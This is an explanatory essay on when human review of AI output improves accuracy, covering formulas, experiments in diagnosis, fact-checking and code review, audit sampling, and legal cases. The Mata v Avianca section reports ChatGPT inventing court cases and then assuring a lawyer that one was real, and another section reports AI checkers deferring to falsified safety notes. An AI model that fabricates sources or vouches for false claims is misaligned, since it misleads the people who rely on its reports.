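Nobody can check most of what they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists some of his own beliefs, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He had no evidence of his own for either, and he doubted that he could ever learn enough mathematics to follow the evidence for relativity.

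Hardwig argues that a person can rationally hold a belief he hasn't checked if he has good reason to think that somebody else has good reason to hold it. Otherwise, the more a society knew, the less rational its members' beliefs would be, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. A person can stop relying on some experts by studying their subject. But Hardwig concludes that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because anyone who tried to do without experts altogether would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

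This argument supports trust in AI only under certain conditions. Hardwig's layperson trusts an expert because the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, and the layperson can ask other experts whether this one is any good. A chatbot user usually lacks these grounds and needs others, such as the AI's record on similar questions. Hardwig accepts that people can't rationally defer to experts if they can't find out who the experts are. Someone who asks a chatbot about tax without knowing how well it answers tax questions is in much the same position.

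Hardwig also points out that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. Someone has to check an AI, even though most of its users don't need to. If each hospital trusts a diagnostic system because other hospitals use it, and none of them has tested it, their trust has no basis.

People also reject advice that they have good reason to follow. Researchers call this form of underreliance "algorithm aversion", a term associated with a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues. It can make reviewed AI output less accurate than unreviewed output, as it did when the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study overruled their AI.

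### When does review improve accuracy?

Let e be the AI's error rate, d the detection rate, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones (the rate of false overrides). Without review, the share of right answers is 1 − e. With review, it consists of the correct outputs that the reviewer leaves alone plus the wrong ones that the reviewer corrects:

accuracy with review = (1 − e) × (1 − f) + e × d

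Subtracting 1 − e gives the change that review makes:

change in accuracy = e × d − (1 − e) × f

Review therefore improves accuracy only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

The left side is the share of outputs where the reviewer removes an error, and the right side is the share where the reviewer adds one.

The accountancy firm's old AI misclassified 100 of 1,000 expenses, and the reviewers caught 70 of those errors. They could have wrongly changed up to 69 of the 900 correct classifications and still corrected more errors than they introduced. With the new AI, they catch 8 of 40 errors. If they wrongly changed 9 of the 960 correct classifications, less than 1%, the firm would be better off without the review.

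The more accurate an AI is, the fewer errors a reviewer can correct and the more right answers they can spoil. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review helps only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the reviewer must be more than 99 times as likely. A reviewer who meets this threshold may still catch few errors. For example, someone who changes an output only after finding that the source documents definitely contradict it will miss many errors but will almost never make things worse.

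### Used cars

The participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* fell well short of the condition. They were 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and each judged whether the prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. An AI gave its own verdict on each listing, which was right 75% of the time because the experimenters had chosen the listings to make it so. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Their accuracy was therefore

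75% − 20.8% + 9.7% = 63.9%

This calculation assumes that everyone who overrode wrong advice chose the right answer. That holds here because there were only two possible answers. With more options, some of those overrides would have replaced one wrong answer with another.

The participants caught 39% of the AI's errors (9.7 out of 25) and wrongly overrode 28% of its correct verdicts (20.8 out of 75). At that rate of false overrides, they would have needed to catch more than 83% of the errors to match the AI alone.

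The group that caught more of the AI's errors was less accurate overall, so an employer who measured only errors caught would have preferred the less accurate group. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict caught 43.8% of its errors and were right 61.8% of the time. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, with an explanation for each. They caught 35.4% of the errors, a difference that could be due to chance, but were right 66.9% of the time because they changed fewer correct verdicts to wrong ones.

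Nobody judged the listings without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI's advice helped. Participants also received a fixed payment however well they did. The experimenters excluded professional dealers and appraisers, who might have known better when to disagree with the AI.

### Diagnosing ear disease

Professionals can also fail to meet the condition, even when AI greatly improves their work. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked 13 ear doctors at various career stages to diagnose 100 images of eardrums as showing a chronic infection with a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. The doctors did this alone and then, three months later, with an AI's diagnosis beside each image.

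| Correct diagnoses | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three professors | 78.7% | 89.7% |
| Five senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% |
| Five junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% |

Over the 1,300 diagnoses, the doctors corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. That is about eight improvements for every new mistake, and the AI probably caused few of the new mistakes. The AI had contradicted the doctor's correct diagnosis in only 13 of the 46. In the other 33, the AI showed the same correct diagnosis the doctor had given three months earlier, but the doctor now chose a different one. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 mistakes to ordinary variation in how a doctor reads the same image on different days.

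The AI alone was right on 95% of the images, more than any of the three groups managed with its help. It was wrong on five images, so the 13 doctors received 65 wrong suggestions in total. The published counts imply that they corrected between 33 and 38 of these, a detection rate of at least 50%. But they also replaced about 100 of the 1,235 correct suggestions with wrong diagnoses, a false override rate of only 8%. Because these overrides outnumbered the corrections, the doctors finished with 64 fewer correct diagnoses than the AI alone would have given.

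When the AI's suggestion differed from a doctor's initial diagnosis and the doctor rejected it, the doctor was right only 31.7% of the time (42.3% for professors and 16.7% for junior residents). Professors rejected such suggestions about twice as often as senior residents did, which may be why they were less accurate than senior residents with the AI, though they had been more accurate without it.

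These results probably make the AI look better than it is. The same two specialists labelled the training and test images, so some of the AI's advantage may come from having learned their habits. Yi and colleagues also discarded every image on which the two specialists disagreed, and these were probably the hardest. Every doctor worked without the AI first, so some of the improvement with it may be due to practice. The doctors also spent a median of three seconds on each image, although they were allowed a minute, and more careful reviewers might have changed fewer correct suggestions to wrong ones.

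### Is the AI usually better alone?

It is not right in general to accept AI output without checking it. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (Fraser, 2026) summarises a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the shortfall was greatest in decision-making tasks. But people with AI did better than people without it in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations.

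Both findings fit the ear experiment, in which doctors using the AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone. The findings don't show that AI should generally work alone, because in some of the experiments the person was better than the AI. The 0.64 is encouraging for an employer considering whether to add AI to existing work, but one deciding whether to keep a reviewer needs to know how the AI performs alone on the same task, which the average can't show.

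Fraser argues that AI, like people, can be useful without being infallible. He still wants scrutiny of language models' answers to be mandatory in medicine, because their errors can be plausible and therefore hard to spot. That is a good reason to worry about the errors, but it also weakens the case for relying on scrutiny to find them. If doctors can't recognise a plausible mistake, checking every answer won't remove it, and they may change some correct answers to wrong ones.

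### Letting the AI decide only some cases

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases and send the rest to people. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. In the first experiment, 1,501 people judged whether statements were true. They saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements given an 80% probability were true.

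The participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). But when the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while following the AI was no better than tossing a coin. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI.

Agarwal and colleagues found that people gave too little weight to the AI mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and much less because they distrusted it. For example, 29% of the statements participants rated as certainly false were true. A campaign to increase trust in AI might therefore do little to reduce this kind of underreliance.

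In a second experiment with new participants, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decided | Correct | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimates | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People with the AI's estimates | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI when confident, people otherwise | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The mixed arrangement was the most accurate and took less than half as much time as having people decide everything. When people handled the uncertain statements, showing them the AI's estimates raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all the benefit came from assigning each statement to either a person or the AI, depending on which was more likely to get it right.

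The arrangement depends on knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust its estimates because they had thousands of statements with known answers. A chatbot's stated confidence would be a poor substitute, because it is often too high.

### When the AI outperforms physicians

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which generalist physicians and Microsoft's diagnostic system worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

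In an earlier version of the study, the system scored 85.5% and 21 physicians scored 20%. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that those physicians could not use textbooks or consult colleagues, as they would in practice. The new study partly addressed this by allowing textbooks and internet searches. Physicians without references scored 22%, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*), so these resources added 14 points and left a gap of 47 points. Hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, according to the same report. The gap between the system and the doctors it might replace could therefore be much smaller.

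If physicians like those in the study reviewed the system by diagnosing the hard cases again and trusting their own answers, accuracy would fall from 83% to 36%. To improve on the system, they would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to replace a right one with a wrong one. They might do this by overruling it only when they found something definite, such as a test result that ruled out its diagnosis. The study tested the system and the physicians separately, so it doesn't show how well physicians would do as reviewers. It also doesn't show what would happen to patients, though Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

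### What is a check worth?

Even a check that improves accuracy may cost more than it saves. Ignoring false overrides for the moment, a check is worth making if

e × d × c > cost of the check

where c is the average cost of an undetected error. Suppose the accountancy firm's new AI is wrong 4% of the time, a careful reviewer would catch 70% of its errors, and a five-minute check costs $4 in wages. If a wrongly classified expense costs $50 to put right later, each check prevents an average loss of 0.04 × 0.7 × $50 = $1.40, and the firm should accept the output. For a vehicle, where a wrong classification might cost $2,000 in tax and penalties, the same check prevents an average loss of $56.

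False overrides reduce the benefit of checking. If the reviewer wrongly changes 1% of the correct vehicle classifications, and those mistakes also cost $2,000 each, they lose the firm an average of about $19 per check. The check is still worth making, since it gains the firm $37 and costs $4. If the firm leaves out what an error costs clients and anyone else affected, it will check too little.

*Counting the Bandages* develops this idea for a reviewer who can decide how long to spend on each draft. Suppose that finding an error in a faulty draft takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it causes 600 minutes of work later. Each minute spent on a faulty draft then has roughly a one in five chance of revealing the error, which would save 590 minutes. Since only a share e of the drafts are faulty, the first minute of checking saves an average of

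e × 590 / 5 = 118 × e minutes

This is more than the minute it costs only if e is above 1/118, or about 0.85%. Below that error rate, checking wastes time.

When the chance of an error in a draft is above the 0.85% threshold, the reviewer should keep looking until the chance that one remains falls to that level. In this model, that takes about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong in 10% of drafts and about 4 minutes if it is wrong in 2%. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until it is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors quicker to find lets fewer through even before that point. If the average search took two and a half minutes instead of five, the threshold would fall to about 0.42%.

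In the model, reviewers know the AI's error rate and never spoil a correct draft, so these figures are only illustrations. But the model can also estimate how much time reviewers lose when they misjudge the error rate. If an AI is wrong in 10% of drafts, a reviewer who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate should therefore assume that the AI is less reliable than it seems.

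### How many clean checks are enough?

A better response to uncertainty is to check a random sample of the AI's output. If the AI's error rate is e, the chance of finding no errors in n outputs is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean outputs in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. In general, the upper limit is close to

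3 / n

so showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks. *Counting the Bandages* applies this rule to its threshold of 0.85% and gets 352 drafts, all checked and all correct, before a reviewer can safely stop. If one of 300 outputs turns out to be wrong, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule works only if the checker finds every error. If the checker finds half of them, 300 clean checks show that the AI's error rate is below 2%, and it takes 600 to show that the rate is below 1%. The checker should therefore redo the work from scratch instead of just reviewing the AI's output.

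An audit's result also applies only to the kind of output in the sample. Suppose the accountancy firm checks 300 expenses from its retail clients, finds no errors and stops reviewing. If it then takes on a construction company, whose invoices mix repairs with new equipment, it will need a new sample to find out how well the AI classifies them. It will also need one if the supplier updates the model or the government changes the tax rules.

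An overall error rate can also hide a weakness in a rare kind of case. If 2% of the expenses are vehicle purchases, a sample of 300 will contain about six. Even if the AI gets all six right, its error rate on vehicles could be as high as 39%. The firm should sample vehicle purchases separately, especially as the AI's mistakes on them cost the most.

### Reasons to review anyway

Accountability can be a reason for people to review AI decisions even when review doesn't make individual decisions more accurate. If an AI rejects a loan application, the applicant may want a person to explain the decision, listen to objections and have the power to change it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that society may prefer people to make the final decision in some fields. Their experiment also suggests that this can reduce accuracy, which was 2.6 points lower when people made every decision than when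 the AI handled the cases on which it was confident. A community might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy in criminal sentencing but not in spam filtering. However, review provides little accountability if the person responsible approves hundreds of decisions a day without reading them.

Review can also reveal that a system has changed. Suppose the accountancy firm starts reviewing only a random 50 of the expenses the AI processes each month. If an update raises the AI's error rate from 1% to 10%, errors in the sample will rise from an average of one every two months to five a month, and the firm will soon know that something is wrong. Without the sample, it might not find out until a tax inspection. The reviewers don't have to overrule the AI on individual expenses, so they can watch for changes without the risk of replacing correct decisions with wrong ones.

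Finally, a reviewer may recognise a case that the AI was never built or tested to handle. Yi and colleagues' system does not cover congenital cholesteatoma, an abnormal growth of skin behind the eardrum that is present from birth. The system can't give that diagnosis, and 300 checks without an error on patients with common conditions would not reveal the omission. A doctor who had seen the condition before might notice it in the image, even if that doctor would do better to follow the AI on most other images.

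## Which working practices reduce overreliance?

Steps that make people think before they accept an AI's answer can reduce overreliance, and so can warnings about particular answers. However, the effects in trials have been modest, and some practices may lead people to reject good advice. There is less evidence for courses on AI's weaknesses.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who write down their own answer before seeing the AI's can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look again. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other forms of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked which ingredient contained the most carbohydrate and what could replace it. A simulated AI gave advice that was right on three quarters of the questions. In some versions of the task, the advice appeared at once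 with an explanation, while in others participants had to answer first, wait, or ask for it.

| Found the right ingredient | No AI | AI with explanations | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the figures, accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain. The effects of the three forcing steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

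Participants found the versions with forcing steps more complex. Those who liked a version more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so staff satisfaction may be a poor basis for a firm's choice of tools. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate such steps better than consumers.

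Answering before consulting the AI has shown no clear advantage among doctors whose AI was usually right. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American physicians work through diagnostic cases with a customised GPT-4. Physicians who consulted it from the start scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who consulted it from the start scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half excluding the six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions.

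GPT-4 alone scored 87% and its output contained no planted errors, so deferring to it was usually the right choice. The trial is therefore better evidence of what physicians lose by answering first than of how well answering first protects them against wrong advice. Everett and colleagues also noticed that when physicians pasted in their own answers, GPT-4's analysis seemed to follow them, despite instructions to work independently. A second opinion is more likely to be independent if users keep their own answer out of the prompt.

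People who write down their own answer first can still shift towards the AI's. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and estimated again. They gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's recommendation. They moved towards the AI whether its recommendation was better or worse than their first estimate, and they moved further under time pressure.

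Another kind of forcing step makes people question the AI's work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group first answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

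People who answered questions about assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. After adjustment for participants' characteristics, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate judgments than no questions. The abstract's claim that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore too strong. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that forcing steps made automation bias worse in some other experiments.

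A gentler version gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions about shortest routes and about spelling and grammar, but complete explanations reduced it more. An explanation can make the answers to such tasks easy to check, so hiding part of it may just make checking harder.

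A firm could also use an AI's help without looking at its answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), wrong AI verdicts significantly lowered people's accuracy when shown with the AI's reasoning or confidence. Help that included no verdict had no significant effect when the AI was wrong. But withholding the answer can also remove the benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw an AI's top two answers gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right, while people who worked on parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers had no measurable gain.

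### Training and warnings

Training is supposed to teach people where AI fails so that they know when to doubt it. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour course still scored lower when given flawed AI advice, NEJM Clinician reported, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* also lacked an untrained group. Its 185 medical students all heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot, but the lecture may have made no difference.

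A firm that sends 50 people on a 20-hour course loses 1,000 working hours. A general warning takes almost no time to add, but people tend to ignore a notice that appears on every answer.

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and concluded that people become less complacent when they put more effort into verification. This suggests that staff should practise finding errors instead of hearing about them. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, for example, fixed far more silent defects once they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. A firm could give its staff a set of old AI outputs, some of them wrong, and show them the correct answers straight after each attempt. An hour of this would take a twentieth of the time that the course took.

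### A traffic light for each recommendation

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi and colleagues, June 2026) reports a randomised trial of a more specific warning. A nudge is a small change in how people see their options that leaves them free to choose. In the trial, 72 physicians with training in AI each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each. Three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

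The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other physicians also saw two cues. One was a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a confidence percentage for that particular recommendation, with a coloured light. The trial's registration explains how the light worked. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour:

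- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the medical tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green meant 100%, and a standard safety warning still appeared.

Reviewers who didn't know which group each physician belonged to scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and a benefit at the lower end of the interval would be small.

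The score covers all six cases. If the nudge helped only on the three cases with errors, it raised scores on those by about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors seem to have lowered scores by about 23 points per affected case, so the nudge might recover about two thirds of the loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. Part of the gain could also have come from physicians making better use of correct advice. Because the physicians saw both cues together, the overall result can't show whether the reminder, the light or the combination helped.

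The light may work less well on an AI's natural mistakes. The researchers inserted the errors, so the models that rated the recommendations may have detected them easily. Natural errors tend to occur in cases that are hard for the model, and those cases may be hard for other models too. GPT-5.1 also helped to rate recommendations from its own model family. A hospital could test for this problem cheaply by running the light on mistakes its AI has already made and counting how often it turns red. If the light works, it requires only a glance from physicians and three extra model queries per case.

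### Planted errors and random audits

Managers can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in the work they check. Airport security uses a similar method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags.

Estimating the detection rate reliably takes a fairly large number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the rate could plausibly be between 36% and 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. A small firm would have to combine results from several reviewers or several months to reach that number.

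Planted errors may also improve the review itself. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time and the firm plants errors in another 5% of outputs, reviewers encounter errors about six times as often as before. They can also learn immediately whether they caught a planted error, whereas feedback on real ones may take months. For office work, the evidence is still mostly indirect and comes from searches for rare images and models of how people respond to pay.

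Testing reviewers by planting errors in AI output takes up some of their time, and software has to remove every planted error they miss before the work reaches a client. A reviewer could also score well by objecting to everything, so the firm should include outputs it knows are correct and count how often reviewers wrongly override them. It is fairer to tell reviewers that the tests exist, but not where they are.

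In a random audit, a colleague redoes a sample of finished work to measure how many errors remain after review. Showing that the error rate is below about 1% would require redoing 300 items and finding no errors, which would take 100 hours at 20 minutes per item. Audits therefore suit short, repetitive work such as expense classification. A law firm that redid 20 briefs and found no errors could conclude only that fewer than about 14% of its briefs contain an error.

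### Sending people only the doubtful cases

A firm can save reviewers' time by showing them only the outputs most likely to be wrong. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, this was more accurate than having people decide every case and took less than half the time.

Checking only the least certain answers also makes review less likely to do harm. Suppose again that an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and that 30 of the errors are among its 100 least certain answers. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 improves accuracy only if they are more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If they check only the 100 least certain, they need to be a little more than twice as likely. Three in ten of those answers are wrong, which should also help the reviewer stay alert.

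The drawback is that nobody checks the other 900 answers, which contain 20 errors. The firm should still check a sample of them in case their error rate rises.

The AI's confidence should not be the only basis for choosing which cases a person checks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) point out in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that full automation may not be the best arrangement, because people may know things that the AI doesn't. An accountant who knows that a client has just replaced its vans should be able to check that client's invoices, however confident the AI is.

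### Using one AI to check another

Using AI to check work is now common. In *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, Woollacott (2026) reports a survey by the research company GWI, which found that UK business leaders use one AI to check another's facts. In the same survey, 56% of leaders had made a major decision based on an AI insight that later proved wrong or misleading. Among the software developers surveyed in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% had no experience of AI code review, and 25% used AI to decide which changes deserved their attention.

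Checking answers with a second AI is fast and cheap, but it misses errors when both systems give the same wrong answer. Suppose one AI gets 40 of 1,000 answers wrong, and a second AI gets half of those 40 wrong too. If their answers match 60% of the time when both are wrong, as they did for the models tested by Kim and colleagues, 12 errors will pass. The other 28 will produce disagreements that a person has to settle, along with any cases in which the second AI disputes a right answer.

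The checker may also defer to what it reads. Liu and Gao (October 2026) tested this in *Trusting the Tool* using static analysis, in which a tool looks for faults in code without running it. They asked language models to judge whether code was safe and attached notes from such a tool. They falsified some of the notes to indicate that a missing safety check was present (a false assurance) or that an existing one was missing (a false alarm). They tested 11 model configurations from four companies on 916 pairs of vulnerable and repaired code.

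False assurances lowered the models' detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. Missing a vulnerability after a false assurance resembles an error of omission in people. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. The models disputed alarms far more often than assurances, and sometimes an alarm led them to look for the safety check and find it.

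Telling the models to be careful did not reliably help. The most promising instruction, which told them to treat each assurance as a claim to verify, raised accuracy in early tests but not on new code. Checking each claim in a separate query, then showing the model which claims had failed, raised one model's accuracy by 12 points when the assurances were false. For another model, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

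These results come from code, so they may not carry over fully to contracts or medical notes. Still, a firm that uses AI to check AI can sensibly give the checker the source documents without the first AI's assurances and have each claim checked separately. The firm should also treat the checker's objections as more informative than its approval.

### When there is too much to review

All these practices need reviewers with enough time. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

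The company's volume of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

As volume grew, roughly nine times as many pull requests received no human review. Yet pull requests labelled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. The decline in human review therefore seems to come more from overload and a company decision to automate review than from special trust in AI's code.

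The share of changes that developers later reverted (undid) did not rise. However, the revert rate leaves out defects that nobody has noticed, defects that a developer repairs with a new change, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. It can also stay flat while developers miss more defects. If they notice and revert 40% of 50 serious defects, they make 20 reverts and miss 30 defects. If the number of defects doubles and they notice only 20%, they still make 20 reverts but miss 80 defects.

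He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change and found no sign of an increase. The evidence supports their conclusion that quality did not suddenly drop, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out slower damage. They recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may go ahead without a human reviewer.

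Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects at 224 organisations. Human review was typically 8.1 percentage points less common for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few productive people may account for it. Among contributors who ran fleets of AI agents, the share of pull requests with human review fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% for the same people in early 2024, before they had such tools, so AI can't fully explain their low rate of review.

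### Checking an AI-drafted brief

Suppose a lawyer asks an AI to draft a brief (a written argument for a court) that cites 25 cases and states 40 facts from the evidence. The times and error rates below are illustrative assumptions, which a firm should replace with its own figures.

| Part of the brief | What the lawyer does | Assumed error rate | Assumed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing arguments and cases | Outlines the argument first, then searches independently | One serious omission in five briefs | 80 minutes |
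| 25 citations | Checks all | 4% | 150 minutes |
| 10 facts the argument depends on | Checks all | 2% | 20 minutes |
| 30 background facts | Checks 10 at random | 2% | 20 minutes |
| Grammar, headings and standard wording | Accepts after one reading | Errors do little harm | 20 minutes |

The checks take 4 hours and 50 minutes. If the lawyer would need 12 hours to write the brief without AI, she still saves about 7 hours.

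Before she opens the draft, she spends 20 minutes listing the arguments she expects, the cases that should control the outcome and the best case for the other side. She then spends an hour searching for cases that the draft may have left out.

She checks every citation because one bad citation can do serious damage. At a 4% error rate, about 64% of such drafts would contain at least one bad citation. She opens each cited case in a legal database and confirms that it exists, that the quotation is accurate, that the case supports the sentence that cites it, and that no later court has overruled it.

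She then asks a second AI to compare each cited passage with the sentence that relies on it, one pair at a time and without the rest of the draft. She looks again if it flags a problem, and still does all her own checks if it doesn't.

As a compromise, she can check a random 10 of the 30 background facts, such as the date of a routine meeting, and check the other 20 only if she finds an error. If 3 of the 30 are wrong, she has a 72% chance of finding at least one in the sample. If only one is wrong, the chance is 33%. After a clean sample, the remaining 20 facts would contain 0.4 errors on average and take 40 minutes to check, or 100 minutes for each error found. She should stop there only if leaving such an error in the brief would do less harm than losing 100 minutes of work. She should always check a date that could decide whether the claim is out of time.

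Twice a year, the firm gives its lawyers a practice brief with planted errors, including a misquoted judgment, an overruled case and a missing precedent. If they catch the misquotation but miss the overruled case, the firm should allow more time for checking whether later judgments have overruled the cited cases, even if that means checking fewer background facts.

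## What has happened when output was not checked, and how has the law responded?

Wrong computer output that nobody caught in time has led to fines, a partial refund, wrongful imprisonment and the deaths of more than 100 schoolchildren. Courts have responded mainly by punishing the professionals who signed the work. European law will also require developers to design some AI systems so that people can oversee them. Four cases show how errors got through, though in one the software was not AI, and in another AI's role is disputed.

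### Invented cases in court

In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, a passenger suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, filed a brief in a New York federal court that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz, who did the research, assumed that ChatGPT worked like a search engine and could not invent a case. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the citations. Either of them could have looked the cases up in a legal database, as Avianca's lawyers did.

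Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it replied that it was. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, the lawyers handed in text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. Castel objected that the lawyers had not checked ChatGPT's work and had stood by the cases after the court and their opponents questioned them. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool.

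Two years later, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled hoping that the publicity would "inoculate" other lawyers against the same mistake. His post was about a database of such cases maintained by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. The database has grown quickly. The first two counts below come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the third from the legal technology company Vaquill.

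| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 came from the United States. Many involved people who had no lawyer and no legal training.

Lawyers can also rely on AI without deciding to use it. In a recent English case, a senior prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. According to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the reference apparently came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

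In other cases, each person assumed that somebody else had checked the output. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, an English case from 2025, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The solicitor had relied on research that his client had done with the help of AI.

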